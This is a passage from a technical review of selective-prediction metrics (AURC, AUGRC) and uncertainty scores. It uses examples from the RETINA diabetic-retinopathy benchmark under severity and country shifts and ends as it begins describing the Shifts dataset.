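AURC depends on both the classifier's accuracy and the order of its uncertainty scores. A classifier that is wrong 5% of the time and assigns its uncertainty at random has an AURC of about 0.05. This is better than the 0.13 for the five predictions in perfect order, even though the classifier's uncertainty scores are useless. An ensemble is usually more accurate than a single network, so it can have a better AURC without having better uncertainty scores. *A Novel Characterization of the Population Area Under the Risk Coverage Curve* (Zhou, Van Landeghem and colleagues, 2025) cites earlier work suggesting that ensembles help mainly by improving the predictions, not the uncertainty estimates.

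The obvious alternative is an AUROC with the wrong predictions as positives, which measures only how well the uncertainty estimates rank wrong predictions above correct ones. Ding, Liu and colleagues (2019), in *Revisiting the Evaluation of Uncertainty Estimation*, showed how it can mislead. They took a network with 95.3% accuracy on the 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images and changed the 300 correct answers it was least certain about into wrong ones. The altered network is no better than the original at any coverage, but its AUROC rose from 0.937 to 0.981 because the new errors are easy to detect. The AURC correctly got worse, rising from 0.0044 to 0.0061.

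Jaeger and colleagues found a real case of the same problem. On both CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, ConfidNet, which adds a second network to predict whether the classifier is right, had a better AUROC than Monte Carlo dropout. But dropout made the classifier itself more accurate and had the lower AURC. They concluded that AURC should be the main measure because it reflects the errors a method prevents as well as those it detects.

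Excess-AURC still depends on accuracy, although it was meant to remove that dependence. With a large test set and an error rate e, a perfect ordering has no errors until coverage reaches 1 − e. Beyond that, its risk at coverage c is 1 − (1 − e)/c. The area under its risk-coverage curve is therefore e + (1 − e) ln(1 − e). A random ordering has an area of e, so its excess over the perfect ordering is −(1 − e) ln(1 − e), which is 0.31 when the error rate is 40% and 0.05 when it is 5%. The excess is about six times as large in the first case, even though both orderings are equally uninformative.

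Normalized AURC gives every random ordering the same value, but like the AUROC, it can improve when a classifier makes more errors that are easy to detect. Applying the formula to the figures from Ding and colleagues gives about 0.07 for the original network and 0.04 for the altered one, an improvement even though the altered network gets 300 more predictions wrong. Normalized AURC is safest for comparing scores computed from the same classifier, because the classifier's accuracy is then fixed.

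### Ties, endpoints and confident errors

Two programs can compute different areas from the same predictions when some scores are tied. Suppose the three most certain of the five predictions have the same score and one of the three is wrong. Some code still adds them to the curve one at a time, in the order they are stored. The AURC is then 0.50 if the wrong prediction comes first and 0.20 if it comes last.

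Jaeger and colleagues found this fault in one public implementation and a different one in another. The second program correctly accepted tied predictions together but had no endpoint for the curve, so the risk dropped to zero below the lowest coverage it had calculated. In the example, the curve would start at 60% coverage and the area to the left would count as zero, giving a total of about 0.12. If the risk stays at 1/3 down to zero coverage, as in their corrected code, the total is 0.32. The faulty version gives a better score to a method with many ties among its most certain predictions.

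Such ties are common. A classifier turns its raw outputs into probabilities with a function called softmax, and a computer rounds a probability very close to 1 to exactly 1. Jaeger and colleagues tested a large pretrained vision transformer on CIFAR-10. With the standard 32-bit numbers, rounding affected 82% of the predictions, and the AURC was 0.0035. With 64-bit numbers, the AURC fell to 0.00095. The model and its accuracy were the same, so a researcher who used the default setting could have made the model's uncertainty estimates look much worse than they were.

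Even a correct calculation gives a great deal of weight to errors among the most certain predictions. In the five-prediction example, an error in first place adds to the risk at all five coverages, by 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and 1/5. An error in last place adds 1/5 once. Their contributions to the AURC are 0.46 and 0.04. Zhou and colleagues worked out the general formula. If G is the share of inputs that are no more certain than x, then

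AURC = average of −ln(1 − G(x)) · ℓ(y, h(x))

The weights average 1. An error at median certainty has a weight of 0.69, and one at the 99.9th percentile has a weight of 6.9.

They also studied how well a finite test set estimates this average. Replacing G with each input's rank divided by n + 1 gives a second estimate, which is always lower than the usual one when there are errors. For the five predictions, the second estimate is 0.175 and the usual one is 0.197. Both approach the true value as the test set grows, so the choice matters mainly for small test sets.

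### AUGRC

Three of the four people who recommended AURC in 2022 later helped to write a paper against it. Traub, Bungert and colleagues (2024), in *Overcoming Common Flaws in the Evaluation of Selective Classification Systems*, argue that selective risk is suitable for describing one chosen threshold but not for averaging over all of them. It answers the question of a patient whose scan the system has already accepted. To judge the whole system, they divide the accepted errors by the number of all inputs, including rejected ones:

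generalized risk = (1/n) Σ c(xᵢ) ℓ(yᵢ, h(xᵢ))

Generalized risk is selective risk multiplied by coverage. For a loss of 0 or 1, it is the share of all cases that the system accepts and gets wrong. The area under the generalized risk-coverage curve (AUGRC) averages this risk over all coverages. The retention curves of the Shifts benchmark use the same idea.

For the five predictions, the generalized risks are 0, 0, 1/5, 1/5 and 2/5, with an average of 0.16. Traub and colleagues also give a formula in terms of the accuracy a and the AUROC for detecting errors:

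AUGRC = (1 − AUROC) · a(1 − a) + ½(1 − a)²

Here a is 0.6. Of the six pairs of one right and one wrong prediction, five are in the correct order, so the AUROC is 5/6. The formula gives 0.04 + 0.08 = 0.12. The two results differ because the formula assumes a continuous curve. Joining the points with straight lines, starting from zero risk at zero coverage, also gives 0.12. The gap is the error rate divided by 2n, so it is negligible for a test set of thousands.

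The AUGRC is the probability that, of two predictions picked at random, the first is wrong and the system is more certain of it than of the second. Each error is therefore weighted by G, its rank by certainty, so the most certain error counts only twice as much as one at the median.

The change can reverse which of two systems scores better. Suppose each system makes ten predictions. System A is wrong on its most certain and least certain predictions. System B is wrong on its fourth, fifth and sixth most certain predictions.

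| | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 0.80 | 0.70 |
| AUROC for detecting errors | 0.50 | 0.43 |
| AURC (lower is better) | 0.303 | 0.259 |
| AUGRC (lower is better) | 0.100 | 0.165 |

System A is more accurate and ranks its errors better, yet its AURC is worse because of one confident mistake. AUGRC always improves when either accuracy or AUROC rises and the other stays the same, so it can't produce this reversal. Traub and colleagues found a similar case on CIFAR-10, where one method was more accurate and ranked its errors better than another but had a worse AURC, largely because of four confident errors out of 446. The images in those four errors were ambiguous or mislabeled, so a few labeling mistakes can change which method scores best.

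Traub and colleagues then compared 13 uncertainty scores on six datasets. Switching from AURC to AUGRC changed the top three scores on five of the datasets, and the rankings were stable when they resampled the test data 500 times. On the BREEDS dataset, for example, a network's confidence averaged over Monte Carlo dropout passes fell from third place to seventh. The practical effect was smaller than these changes in rank suggest. The seventh-place score had an AUGRC of 0.0069, compared with 0.0063 for the first-place score, and on the original test sets the best score, or group of tied scores, was the same under both measures for all six datasets.

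Whether AURC's weight on confident errors is a fault depends on how people will use the system. A hospital that trusted only the most certain tenth of System A's predictions would be wrong every time, and AURC reflects that. AUGRC is better for estimating how many errors will go undetected in total. If the hospital knows it can refer 20% of scans, the risk at 80% coverage is more useful than AURC or AUGRC.

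AUGRC has not replaced AURC. Zhou and colleagues describe AURC as the foremost measure for selective classifiers, and they fine-tuned networks to reduce it directly. *When should we trust the annotation?* (Jürgens, De Waele and colleagues, 2026) reports normalized AURC and the coverage each score achieves at a guaranteed risk.

### Total uncertainty is the right score

All of these measures reward a score for ordering inputs by expected loss, and that is a problem for anyone who wants to test epistemic uncertainty. Hofman, Sale and Hüllermeier (2025), in *Uncertainty Quantification with Proper Scoring Rules*, divide the expected loss into two parts:

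expected loss = loss of the best possible prediction + excess loss

The first part is irreducible and corresponds to aleatoric uncertainty. The second part, the regret, corresponds to epistemic uncertainty. Selection should use the sum of the two, because a mistake is equally bad whichever part it came from. The model's estimate of this sum is its total uncertainty. Hofman and colleagues conclude that total uncertainty is the right score for selective prediction. They call the common practice of judging epistemic scores by these curves "somewhat questionable".

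An accurate epistemic score can do badly at selective prediction because it leaves out errors that come from ambiguous inputs. Suppose both members of an ensemble give a 0.5 chance that one patient needs a cast, and they are right that the scan is ambiguous. For a second patient they give 0.9 and 0.7. The mutual information is 0 for the first scan and about 0.05 bits for the second, so an epistemic selector refers the second patient to a doctor before the first. But the system has a 50% chance of being wrong about the first patient and, if its average of 0.8 is correct, a 20% chance of being wrong about the second.

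A model with no epistemic estimate can also do very well. With a loss of 0 or 1, total uncertainty is one minus the highest probability in the averaged prediction, and an ordinary network produces such a probability in a single pass. The score can also come from a separate model that does not distinguish ignorance from ambiguity. Franc and colleagues trained such a model to predict the losses of an existing classifier, and proved that with enough data this method finds the best ordering.

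The measure of total uncertainty also has to match the loss used in the test. Suppose a model gives three labels probabilities of 0.5, 0.5 and 0 for one input and 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2 for another. The entropy is lower for the first input (1 bit) than for the second (1.37 bits), yet the model is more likely to be wrong about the first. Hofman and colleagues tested this with a random forest, an ensemble of decision trees, on data about types of forest cover. The measure derived from the same loss as the test performed best, and the difference was largest for the error rate. With only two labels, all the measures rank inputs in the same order.

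Epistemic scores were weak at selective prediction across the experiments. Jaeger and colleagues compared scores from a single run of a network with scores from 50 Monte Carlo dropout passes. They used two datasets, CIFAR-100 and iWildCam, which contains wildlife photographs from automatic cameras. The table shows the AURC (lower is better). In the last two rows, every image of an unseen class counts as an error.

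| Test images | Confidence, one pass | Confidence, 50 passes | Average entropy (aleatoric) | Mutual information (epistemic) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100, ordinary | 0.070 | 0.067 | 0.073 | 0.077 |
| CIFAR-100, corrupted | 0.289 | 0.269 | 0.274 | 0.282 |
| iWildCam, new cameras | 0.070 | 0.066 | 0.068 | 0.071 |
| iWildCam, unseen species | 0.217 | 0.180 | 0.175 | 0.218 |
| CIFAR-100 network, images from other classes | 0.321 | 0.318 | 0.308 | 0.302 |

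On ordinary images, a score from one pass through a network beat the mutual information from 50 passes. Mutual information led only in the last row, although it should have done best on the shifted images, where the model has most to learn. Jaeger and colleagues concluded that the tests gave no clear way to distinguish aleatoric from epistemic uncertainty. In their whole study, no published method beat the classifier's simple confidence over a realistic range of failures.

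Total uncertainty also outperforms epistemic uncertainty at selective prediction in regression. In *Uncertainty Quantification for Regression using Proper Scoring Rules* (2025), total uncertainty scores based on the logarithmic loss averaged about 0.32 on a measure of selective prediction where lower is better, while the corresponding epistemic scores averaged about 0.40.

### When epistemic uncertainty helps

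The reply to this objection is that epistemic error is part of the total, so a selector that ignores it will accept predictions it should reject. How much this matters depends on the mix of inputs. Suppose a model reads three kinds of wrist scan, with these error rates:

| Kind of scan | Best possible error rate | Added by the model's ignorance | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 5% | 0% | 5% |
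| Ambiguous fracture | 40% | 0% | 40% |
| Rare bone disease | 2% | 30% | 32% |

At the clinic that supplied the training data, 89% of scans are ordinary, 10% are ambiguous and 1% show the disease. At a second clinic, 60% are ordinary, 10% are ambiguous and 30% show the disease. Each clinic refers 40% of its scans to a doctor, using a score that perfectly measures the quantity in one of the columns and breaks ties at random. The table shows the error rate on the remaining scans.

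| Score | First clinic | Second clinic |
|---|---|---|
| Aleatoric | 5.5% | 18.5% |
| Epistemic | 8.5% | 10.0% |
| Total | 5.0% | 5.0% |

At the first clinic, ignoring epistemic uncertainty barely raises the error rate, because the disease is so rare. At the second, it more than triples the error rate, and even the epistemic score alone does better than the aleatoric score. So the reply holds when ignorance causes a large share of the errors and that share differs between inputs. It holds completely if the irreducible error is the same for every input, because ranking inputs by total loss then gives the same order as ranking them by regret. That condition is roughly met in tasks where an expert could label every image with certainty.

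Distribution shift makes these conditions more likely but does not guarantee them. A shift can also add irreducible error by making inputs noisier, for example by blurring the images. The score also has to reflect what the model doesn't know. If all the members of an ensemble make the same confident mistake about the rare disease, mutual information and total uncertainty are both low, and neither flags the error.

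Jürgens and colleagues provide a good test of the reply because they deliberately use unfamiliar test data. Their model identifies a molecule from its mass spectrum, a record of the fragments it breaks into, by ranking up to 256 candidates. No test molecule appears in the training set, and each differs in structure from every training molecule by at least a minimum distance. An ensemble of five networks ranked the right molecule first for only 13% of spectra, which left many errors to catch. The table gives the normalized AURC. In the second column, a prediction counts as right if the correct molecule is among the top 20.

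| Score | Top candidate | Top 20 |
|---|---|---|
| Total | 0.347 | 0.359 |
| Aleatoric | 0.364 | 0.407 |
| Highest candidate probability | 0.366 | 0.498 |
| Epistemic | 0.438 | 0.485 |

Total uncertainty did much better than the epistemic part alone, as Hofman and colleagues would predict. But it also did better than the aleatoric part alone, and since total uncertainty is the sum of the two, the epistemic part must have added useful information. The gain over the aleatoric part was small for the top candidate and larger for the top 20. With Monte Carlo dropout instead of an ensemble, it shrank to 0.004 for the top candidate and 0.019 for the top 20.

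Whether a score measured total, aleatoric or epistemic uncertainty mattered less than what the uncertainty was about. The network first predicts which of 4,096 chemical features the molecule has, then uses those predictions to rank the candidates. For all three types, scores based on uncertainty about the features had a normalized AURC of more than 0.9 for the top candidate, hardly better than random. A model can have low uncertainty about the features and still be unable to choose between two similar molecules. Measures of how far a spectrum was from the training data were even worse, at about 0.98, although every test molecule was new.

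A low AURC for total uncertainty is therefore weak evidence that the epistemic estimate is good. Comparing it with the AURC for aleatoric uncertainty from the same ensemble is more informative, because the predictions and errors are identical and the two uncertainty scores differ only by the epistemic part.

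## Referring uncertain retinal scans to a doctor

Diabetic retinopathy is damage to the retina caused by diabetes, and a leading cause of blindness. Eye specialists grade photographs of the retina from 0 (no disease) to 4 (the most severe form). Under international guidelines, a patient with grade 2 (moderate disease) or higher should see a specialist. Studies of automated diagnosis usually combine grades 2 to 4 into one label, sight-threatening disease, and grades 0 and 1 into another. This section calls scans in the second group "healthy", though some show mild disease.

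### How the test works

*Benchmarking Bayesian Deep Learning on Diabetic Retinopathy Detection Tasks* (Band, Rudner and colleagues, 2022) describes how a clinic could apply selective prediction to retinal scans. A network estimates the probability that a scan shows sight-threatening disease, and a doctor reads every scan whose uncertainty is above a threshold. The usual score is total uncertainty, measured by the entropy of the averaged prediction. With two labels, doctors therefore read the scans whose averaged probability is closest to 0.5.

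No doctor takes part in the experiments, and the researcher leaves the referred scans out of the results. Retinal studies usually report results at a few referral rates instead of an AURC. They measure accuracy and diagnostic AUC, which is the AUROC of the predicted probability of disease, with diseased scans as the positives, given as a percentage.

### The first studies

Christian Leibig and colleagues introduced this test in 2017, in *Leveraging Uncertainty Information from Deep Neural Networks for Disease Detection*. *Uncertainty-aware deep learning methods for robust diabetic retinopathy classification* (Jaskari, Sahlsten and colleagues, 2022) summarizes their work. Leibig's team trained a Monte Carlo dropout network on EyePACS, a large collection of American scans, and tested it on other EyePACS scans and on Messidor, a French collection. It was more robust than a standard network.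 They tried both the entropy of the averaged prediction and the standard deviation of the network's outputs across dropout passes as referral scores. The two worked about equally well, although the standard deviation is closer to an epistemic score because it measures only disagreement between passes.

Filos and colleagues at Oxford turned the experiment into a public benchmark in 2019. They used 35,126 EyePACS scans for training and validation and 53,576 for testing, of which about 19% showed sight-threatening disease. They also tested their networks on APTOS, a collection from India with different patients and cameras. They trained nine small networks for each method, each with about 2.5 million weights.

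Filos and colleagues compared Monte Carlo dropout with a deterministic network, which has fixed weights. The comparison is unusually clean because both methods used the same trained networks and differed only in whether dropout was left on after training. Without referral, the two had almost the same accuracy on American scans, 84.5% and 84.2%. After the most uncertain half were referred, dropout reached 91.3% and the deterministic network only 86.1%. Filos and colleagues concluded that methods that capture epistemic uncertainty perform much better. Referral also helped on the Indian scans, raising dropout's diagnostic AUC from 74.0 to 79.9.

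Dropout's advantage became much smaller when the group moved to larger networks. In the 2019 study, referring half of the American scans cut the error rate by 44% with dropout and by 12% with the deterministic network. In the later study by Band and colleagues, it cut the error rate by 71% with dropout and by 64% with the deterministic network. Jaskari and colleagues also got good uncertainty estimates from a deterministic network, and thought the likely reason was strong regularization, which discourages large weights during training. So part of the original gap probably came from a weak deterministic baseline.

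### RETINA and the Severity Shift

Band and colleagues, several of whom had worked on the 2019 benchmark, called their new version RETINA. It uses ResNet-50, a standard image network with about ten times as many weights as the network in the earlier benchmark. They compared a deterministic network, five approximate Bayesian methods and a three-network ensemble of each, for twelve methods in total. They tried more than 400 configurations and retrained the chosen ones six times with different random seeds. The main addition was two tests on scans that differ from the training data in a specific way.

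The Severity Shift simulates a clinic that has few examples of advanced disease. The networks train on 33,545 EyePACS scans with grades 0 to 2, then diagnose 3,524 scans with grades 3 and 4. All of the test scans have the same correct label, so diagnostic AUC can't be calculated without healthy scans for comparison. Accuracy is the share of severe cases that the network detects.

| Method | No referral | 50% referred | 70% referred |
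|---|---|---|---|
| Deterministic network | 74.4 | 93.2 | 98.6 |
| Deep ensemble | 74.5 | 89.8 | 97.0 |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 86.4 | 99.5 | 100.0 |
| Mean-field variational inference | 71.5 | 86.7 | 94.1 |
| Radial variational inference | 52.0 | 59.3 | 63.9 |

Radial variational inference is a variant of the mean-field method with less noisy training. Referral improved the accuracy of every method on these scans. Band and colleagues emphasize that dropout reached 100% accuracy at a referral rate of about 50%, nearly 20 percentage points lower than the deterministic network needed. They take this as a sign that accounting for epistemic uncertainty can make diagnosis more reliable.

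The evidence for that is weak, because dropout was already 12 points more accurate before referral. The deep ensemble is a fairer comparison, because it also represents epistemic uncertainty but started level with the deterministic network. After referral it was slightly less accurate than that network, by an amount within the variation between runs. The other variational methods did worse than the deterministic network. The most dangerous errors for this pipeline are severe cases confidently labeled healthy, because no doctor would see those scans. Several networks, including the deterministic and mean-field ones, made many of these errors.

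The severe scans are all diseased, so a network can also score higher on them by labeling more scans diseased, and one that labeled every scan diseased would get 100%. The group smooths the images before training, and changing the strength of the smoothing raised dropout's accuracy on the severe scans from 86.4% to 93.5% but lowered its accuracy on the ordinary test scans from 90.5% to 76.1%.

### The Country Shift

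In the Country Shift, the networks train on all 35,126 American training scans and diagnose 2,929 Indian scans from APTOS. The Indian images are noisier and have visible defects such as blur and poor lighting. The table shows the diagnostic AUC.

| Method | Test scans | No referral | 50% referred | 70% referred |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deterministic network | American | 87.4 | 91.1 | 94.9 |
| Monte Carlo dropout | American | 91.4 | 95.3 | 97.4 |
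| Deep ensemble | American | 90.3 | 91.7 | 95.0 |
| Mean-field variational inference | American | 83.3 | 85.5 | 88.2 |
| Deterministic network | Indian | 92.2 | 80.1 | 55.4 |
| Monte Carlo dropout | Indian | 94.0 | 87.4 | 65.3 |
| Deep ensemble | Indian | 94.2 | 91.2 | 67.4 |
| Mean-field variational inference | Indian | 91.4 | 93.8 | 93.0 |

Referral improved all four methods on American scans. On Indian scans, it lowered the AUC of three of them, and the deterministic network ended up only slightly better than chance. Mean-field variational inference held up best on Indian scans but was the worst of the four on American scans. Dropout was the best on American scans, so a hospital using that data to choose a method would have picked it instead.

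Without referral, all four methods had a higher diagnostic AUC on the Indian scans than on the American ones. Britain's National Health Service sets a minimum standard for automated retinal screening of detecting 85% of diseased eyes and correctly clearing 80% of healthy ones. Only the dropout methods met this standard on the American scans, but nearly every method met it on the Indian scans. Band and colleagues warn that someone who looked only at these figures would conclude that the networks were ready for use in India.

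Diagnostic AUC can be high despite the failure because it depends only on the order of the probabilities, while referral depends on how far they are from 0.5. Suppose a network gives healthy Indian eyes probabilities of disease between 0.6 and 0.9, perhaps because it mistakes image defects for disease, and gives diseased eyes more than 0.95. The AUC is 100 because every diseased eye ranks above every healthy one, but the network classifies every healthy eye as diseased. Referral sends the eyes at 0.6 to a doctor and leaves the network to diagnose those at 0.9, which are its worst mistakes.

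The RETINA networks made very confident mistakes on the Indian scans. The deterministic network misclassified 14% of them, and its average loss, the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the true label, was 2.68. A correct prediction has a loss of at most 0.69, so the wrong ones must have averaged at least 15, which corresponds to a probability of less than one in a million for the true label. A referral system based on the network's confidence cannot catch such errors.

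Testing on a mixture of hospitals can also hide the failure. Averaged over all referral rates, dropout's diagnostic AUC was 94.7 on American scans and 79.7 on Indian scans. It was still 93.9 on the two sets combined, because only 6% of the combined scans were Indian.

### What the falling AUC means

Band and colleagues interpret the fall in AUC as evidence that referral hurts performance. Accuracy on the same Indian scans does not support such a strong conclusion.

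| Method | No referral | 50% referred | 70% referred |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deterministic network | 86.2 | 87.6 | 85.4 |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 86.8 | 88.1 | 88.2 |
| Deep ensemble | 87.5 | 92.4 | 90.1 |
| Mean-field variational inference | 84.1 | 92.1 | 92.7 |

Dropout's AUC fell by almost 29 points while its accuracy rose slightly. The deep ensemble's AUC fell by 3 points when it referred half of the scans, but its error rate also fell, from 12.5% to 7.6%. All twelve methods were more accurate at 50% referral than with no referral, and at 70% only the deterministic network was less accurate than with no referral.

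Accuracy and AUC can diverge because referral changes the mix of diseased and healthy scans. Suppose 100 scans remain after referral, 50 diseased and 50 healthy, and the network correctly labels 43 of each. If it gives one probability to every scan it labels diseased and a lower one to the rest, its accuracy is 86% and its AUC is 86. Now suppose instead that 86 of the remaining scans are diseased and 14 are healthy, and the network gives all of them the same high probability of disease. Its accuracy is still 86%, but its AUC is 50 because the probabilities no longer distinguish the two groups.

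The same thing happened in RETINA without any change of country. In the Severity Shift experiment, the group also tested the networks on ordinary EyePACS scans with grades 0 to 2. For an ensemble of mean-field networks, referring half of these scans raised the accuracy from 89.4% to 96.1%, so the uncertainty estimates were clearly useful, but the diagnostic AUC still fell from 85.2 to 77.7.

Band and colleagues checked whether the mix of grades explained the Country Shift results. They resampled the Indian scans to match the proportions of grades in EyePACS, then repeated the test. The AUC after referral improved slightly but was still much worse than on American scans. They concluded that other differences, such as the cameras or the patients, were responsible. However, they equalized the mix before referral, which can then remove far more healthy scans than diseased ones, or the reverse,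 and distort the AUC again.

When 70% of the Indian scans were referred, most of those remaining were probably diseased. This can be inferred from the area under the precision-recall curve, which is close to the share of diseased scans when the network's ranking is no better than chance. The deterministic network's ranking was close to chance at 70% referral. Its area averaged 92.3% over all referral rates, so even if it was perfect up to a rate of 70%, it must have averaged at least 74% beyond that. If most of the remaining scans were diseased, the typical error would be a healthy eye that the network confidently called diseased, which leads to an unnecessary appointment but not to untreated disease.

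Some methods show the failure even when judged by accuracy. Referring scans at random leaves the error rate on the remaining scans unchanged, so referring the most uncertain 70% should make it much lower. With dropout, the error rate was 79% lower than with random referral on American scans, but only 11% lower on Indian scans. On the Indian scans, the deterministic network did slightly worse than random, while mean-field variational inference still lowered the error rate by 54%. These results suggest that two of the four methods in the table had nearly useless uncertainty estimates on the Indian scans, and that the deep ensemble's estimates were less useful there but still helped.

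Band and colleagues acknowledge that some of the labels are wrong, which may partly explain this. When a network confidently gives the right diagnosis but the label is wrong, the test counts an error that stays in the results at high referral rates. But the ensemble of mean-field networks reached 94.0% accuracy on the Indian scans at 70% referral, so wrong labels alone probably don't explain why dropout reached only 88.2%.

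### Attempts to repeat the result

The 2019 benchmark used the same two collections, and referring 50% of the Indian scans improved every method's AUC. The benchmark's networks were much smaller and had an AUC of only 74 to 77 before referral, so they may have failed in different ways.

Jaskari and colleagues repeated the Country Shift with a deterministic network and nine approximate Bayesian methods, including ensembles. They trained on EyePACS and tested on collections from four countries. The table shows the diagnostic AUC for Monte Carlo dropout.

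| Test scans | No referral | 30% referred | 50% referred |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States (EyePACS) | 95.7 | 97.3 | 98.4 |
| Finland (a hospital district) | 94.4 | 96.7 | 97.3 |
| France (Messidor-2) | 96.9 | 99.1 | 99.7 |
| India (APTOS) | 95.2 | 92.7 | 86.2 |

As more scans were referred, the AUC of all ten methods fell on the Indian scans and rose on the French and Finnish ones. So the result in RETINA was not peculiar to one group's training procedure, but a change of country alone does not produce it. Mean-field variational inference did not repeat its earlier success. Its AUC on the Indian scans fell from 95.6 to 85.2, slightly below dropout's.

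When networks trained on the Finnish scans were tested on American ones, referring half the scans lowered the deterministic network's AUC from 88.3 to 86.5 but raised the dropout network's from 88.2 to 90.4. Results on the Finnish hospital's own scans were also less consistent than those on EyePACS. All these figures are AUCs, so changes in the mix of scans left after referral could affect them too.

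Jaskari and colleagues then had the networks predict all five grades, and the pattern reversed. They measured agreement with the experts' grades using quadratic weighted kappa, which corrects for chance agreement and penalizes large disagreements more than small ones. On their scale, 100 is perfect agreement. When they trained on EyePACS and referred half of the scans by entropy, dropout's kappa rose from 83.0 to 95.9 on the Indian scans but fell from 67.7 to 32.6 on the Finnish ones.

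They also designed an uncertainty score to match the penalties in kappa. The results reversed again with this score. Dropout's kappa rose to 79.6 on the Finnish scans and fell to 51.4 on the Indian ones. The score improved performance on new scans from the collection used for training, as the theory of selective prediction would suggest, but not on scans from every other collection. Kappa also depends on how many scans of each grade remain, so kappa alone does not show whether the uncertainty estimates were good.

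Different grading habits may contribute to these reversals. Jaskari and colleagues point out that treated eyes have no standard grade, so doctors may grade the same outcome differently. Doctors may also grade a poor photograph partly from what they expect, given the patient's age and type of diabetes. Both the images and the definition of each grade may therefore differ between countries.

### Attempts to repair it

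Band and colleagues found that a small set of labeled Indian scans could help even without being used for training. They set aside 733 Indian scans and used them, together with American validation scans, to choose training settings such as the learning rate and dropout rate. The table shows the diagnostic AUC on the remaining Indian scans, averaged over all referral rates.

| Method | Settings chosen on American scans | Settings chosen on both |
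|---|---|---|
| Deterministic network | 74.7 | 76.0 |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 79.7 | 86.1 |
| Deep ensemble | 80.7 | 80.7 |
| Mean-field variational inference | 88.7 | 84.3 |
| Ensemble of function-space networks | 83.2 | 93.8 |

The last method, from *Tractable Function-Space Variational Inference in Bayesian Neural Networks* (Rudner, Chen and colleagues, 2023), starts with a prior over the functions a network can compute instead of a prior over its weights. This lets the designer ask directly for high uncertainty on inputs far from the training data. That was not enough by itself, since the AUC of a single function-space network fell from 94.1 to 77.2 when it referred 70% of the Indian scans. With the new settings, the ensemble's average accuracy across referral rates rose from 90.9% to 94.3% on Indian scans, but its average AUC on American scans fell from 92.6 to 88.5.

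This only partly fixes the problem, and it requires knowing in advance where the network will be used. It did not improve the deep ensemble and may have made mean-field variational inference worse, although that method's results varied considerably between runs.

Small technical choices had effects of similar size. Changing how the images were smoothed raised the deep ensemble's AUC on the Indian scans at 70% referral from 67.4 to 82.2, but its accuracy only from 90.1% to 91.7%. When a preprocessing setting matters this much, a difference between two uncertainty methods on one pair of collections is weak evidence that one is better in general. The error bars in RETINA reflect variation between training runs, not between hospitals, and it tests only one example of each kind of shift.

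### What referral measures

RETINA's referral results all use total uncertainty, so they don't measure the quality of the epistemic estimates alone. Band and colleagues chose total uncertainty, reasoning that either epistemic or aleatoric uncertainty can lead to a wrong diagnosis. This is the right choice for a clinic, but it means a method can do well just by recognizing ambiguous scans.

Band and colleagues also tested how well the same total uncertainty scores separated severe scans from ordinary ones. On the Severity Shift, this ranked the methods in almost the opposite order from the referral test. The ensemble of radial networks separated the scans best, with an AUROC of 79.7%, but it was close to useless for diagnosis, catching only 54% of the severe cases without referral and 58% after referring half the scans. Dropout separated them worst, with an AUROC of 34.9%, but had nearly the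 best results after referral.

Dropout's low AUROC means that it was usually more certain about severe scans than about ordinary ones. Band and colleagues had expected a good network to classify the severe scans correctly but with more uncertainty. However, severe disease often has the same signs as moderate disease in a stronger form, so a network that has learned those signs can be justifiably confident about severe scans, which lowers its score on the separation test.

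On the Country Shift, low separation indicated a problem. Dropout's AUROC was 37.6%, so it was usually more certain about an Indian scan than about an American one, even though it made more errors on the Indian scans. A clinic would face an additional problem because it would use a fixed threshold, whereas the experiments refer a fixed share of each test set. If the clinic set its threshold on American scans, the network would probably refer a smaller share of the Indian scans, which need a doctor's review more often.

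### Scores for the most serious grades

A more recent study, *Not Just How Much, But Where*, uses epistemic scores directly and treats some errors as worse than others. It starts from the observation that mutual information is one number, so it cannot show whether a network is unsure between two harmless grades or between a harmless and a serious one. The proposed score gives each class k its own value:

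Cₖ = variance of pₖ / (2 × average of pₖ)

Here pₖ is the probability that one pass through the network gives to class k, and the variance and average are over passes. Adding the scores for all classes gives approximately the mutual information. Dividing by the average keeps rare classes from scoring low just because their probabilities are too small to vary much. For example, if a class's probability has a standard deviation of 0.05 across passes, its score is about 0.002 when its average is 0.6 and about 0.021 when its average is 0.06.

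The experiment pooled 39,970 scans from EyePACS, APTOS and Messidor-2 and merged the two most severe grades. The network made 30 passes for each scan and referred the scans with the highest uncertainty scores. The experiment measured success by the miss rate, which is the share of unreferred serious cases (moderate disease or worse) that the network called safe. The table shows the miss rate when the network refers 20% of scans, and the area under the miss-rate curve across all referral rates. Lower is better for both.

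| Referral score | Miss rate at 20% referral | Area under the curve |
|---|---|---|
| Entropy (total uncertainty) | 0.401 | 0.604 |
| Mutual information | 0.339 | 0.436 |
| Variance, highest among serious classes | 0.379 | 0.606 |
| Cₖ, highest among serious classes | 0.302 | 0.285 |

The epistemic scores beat total uncertainty here, except for the raw variance, which did no better than entropy on the area. This is consistent with the argument that total uncertainty is the right score for selective prediction, because the test counts only one kind of error and entropy is not designed for that loss. Chow's rule suggests a simpler score for scans the network is about to classify as safe, namely the probability it assigns to serious disease. The study did not include this score among its ten, so the improvement could come from concentrating on the serious grades rather than from measuring epistemic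 uncertainty well.

The best score also depended on the method used to produce the passes. With Monte Carlo dropout, the area for the highest Cₖ among serious classes was 0.419, barely better than 0.425 for mutual information. A related score, which detects passes that shift probability between a safe and a serious class, did best at 0.197. It also did best with a deep ensemble of five networks, at 0.223, although it had not been the best with the original network.

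Even with the best score in the table, the network classified 30% of the remaining serious cases as safe after referring a fifth of all scans, which is too many for a clinic to rely on it. The experiment also combined the American, Indian and French collections before dividing the scans into training and test sets. It therefore did not test whether class-specific scores would still work under the Country Shift, where the test scans come from a country missing from the training data.

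## The Shifts dataset: weather, translation and driving

RETINA covers a single medical task. In 2021 the technology company Yandex and researchers at Oxford and Cambridge released Shifts, a broader collection covering weather forecasting, translation and self-driving. Each test set mixes data that resemble the training set with data that do not. The paper *Shifts* (Malinin, Gal and colleagues, 2021) describes the data, reports baseline results and proposes a way to score a model on the whole mixture.

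The weather data contain 10 million records from about 8,000 stations over one year. Each record has 123 features, many of them outputs of existing forecast models. A model uses these features to predict the air temperature and one of nine classes of cloud and precipitation. The translation task is from English to Russian, and the shift is from formal writing to Reddit comments full of slang, typos and emoji. The driving data contain 600,000 ten-second scenes. A model takes the first five seconds as input and predicts where a vehicle will go in the next five.

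| Task | Training data | Familiar test data | Shifted test data |
|---|---|---|---|
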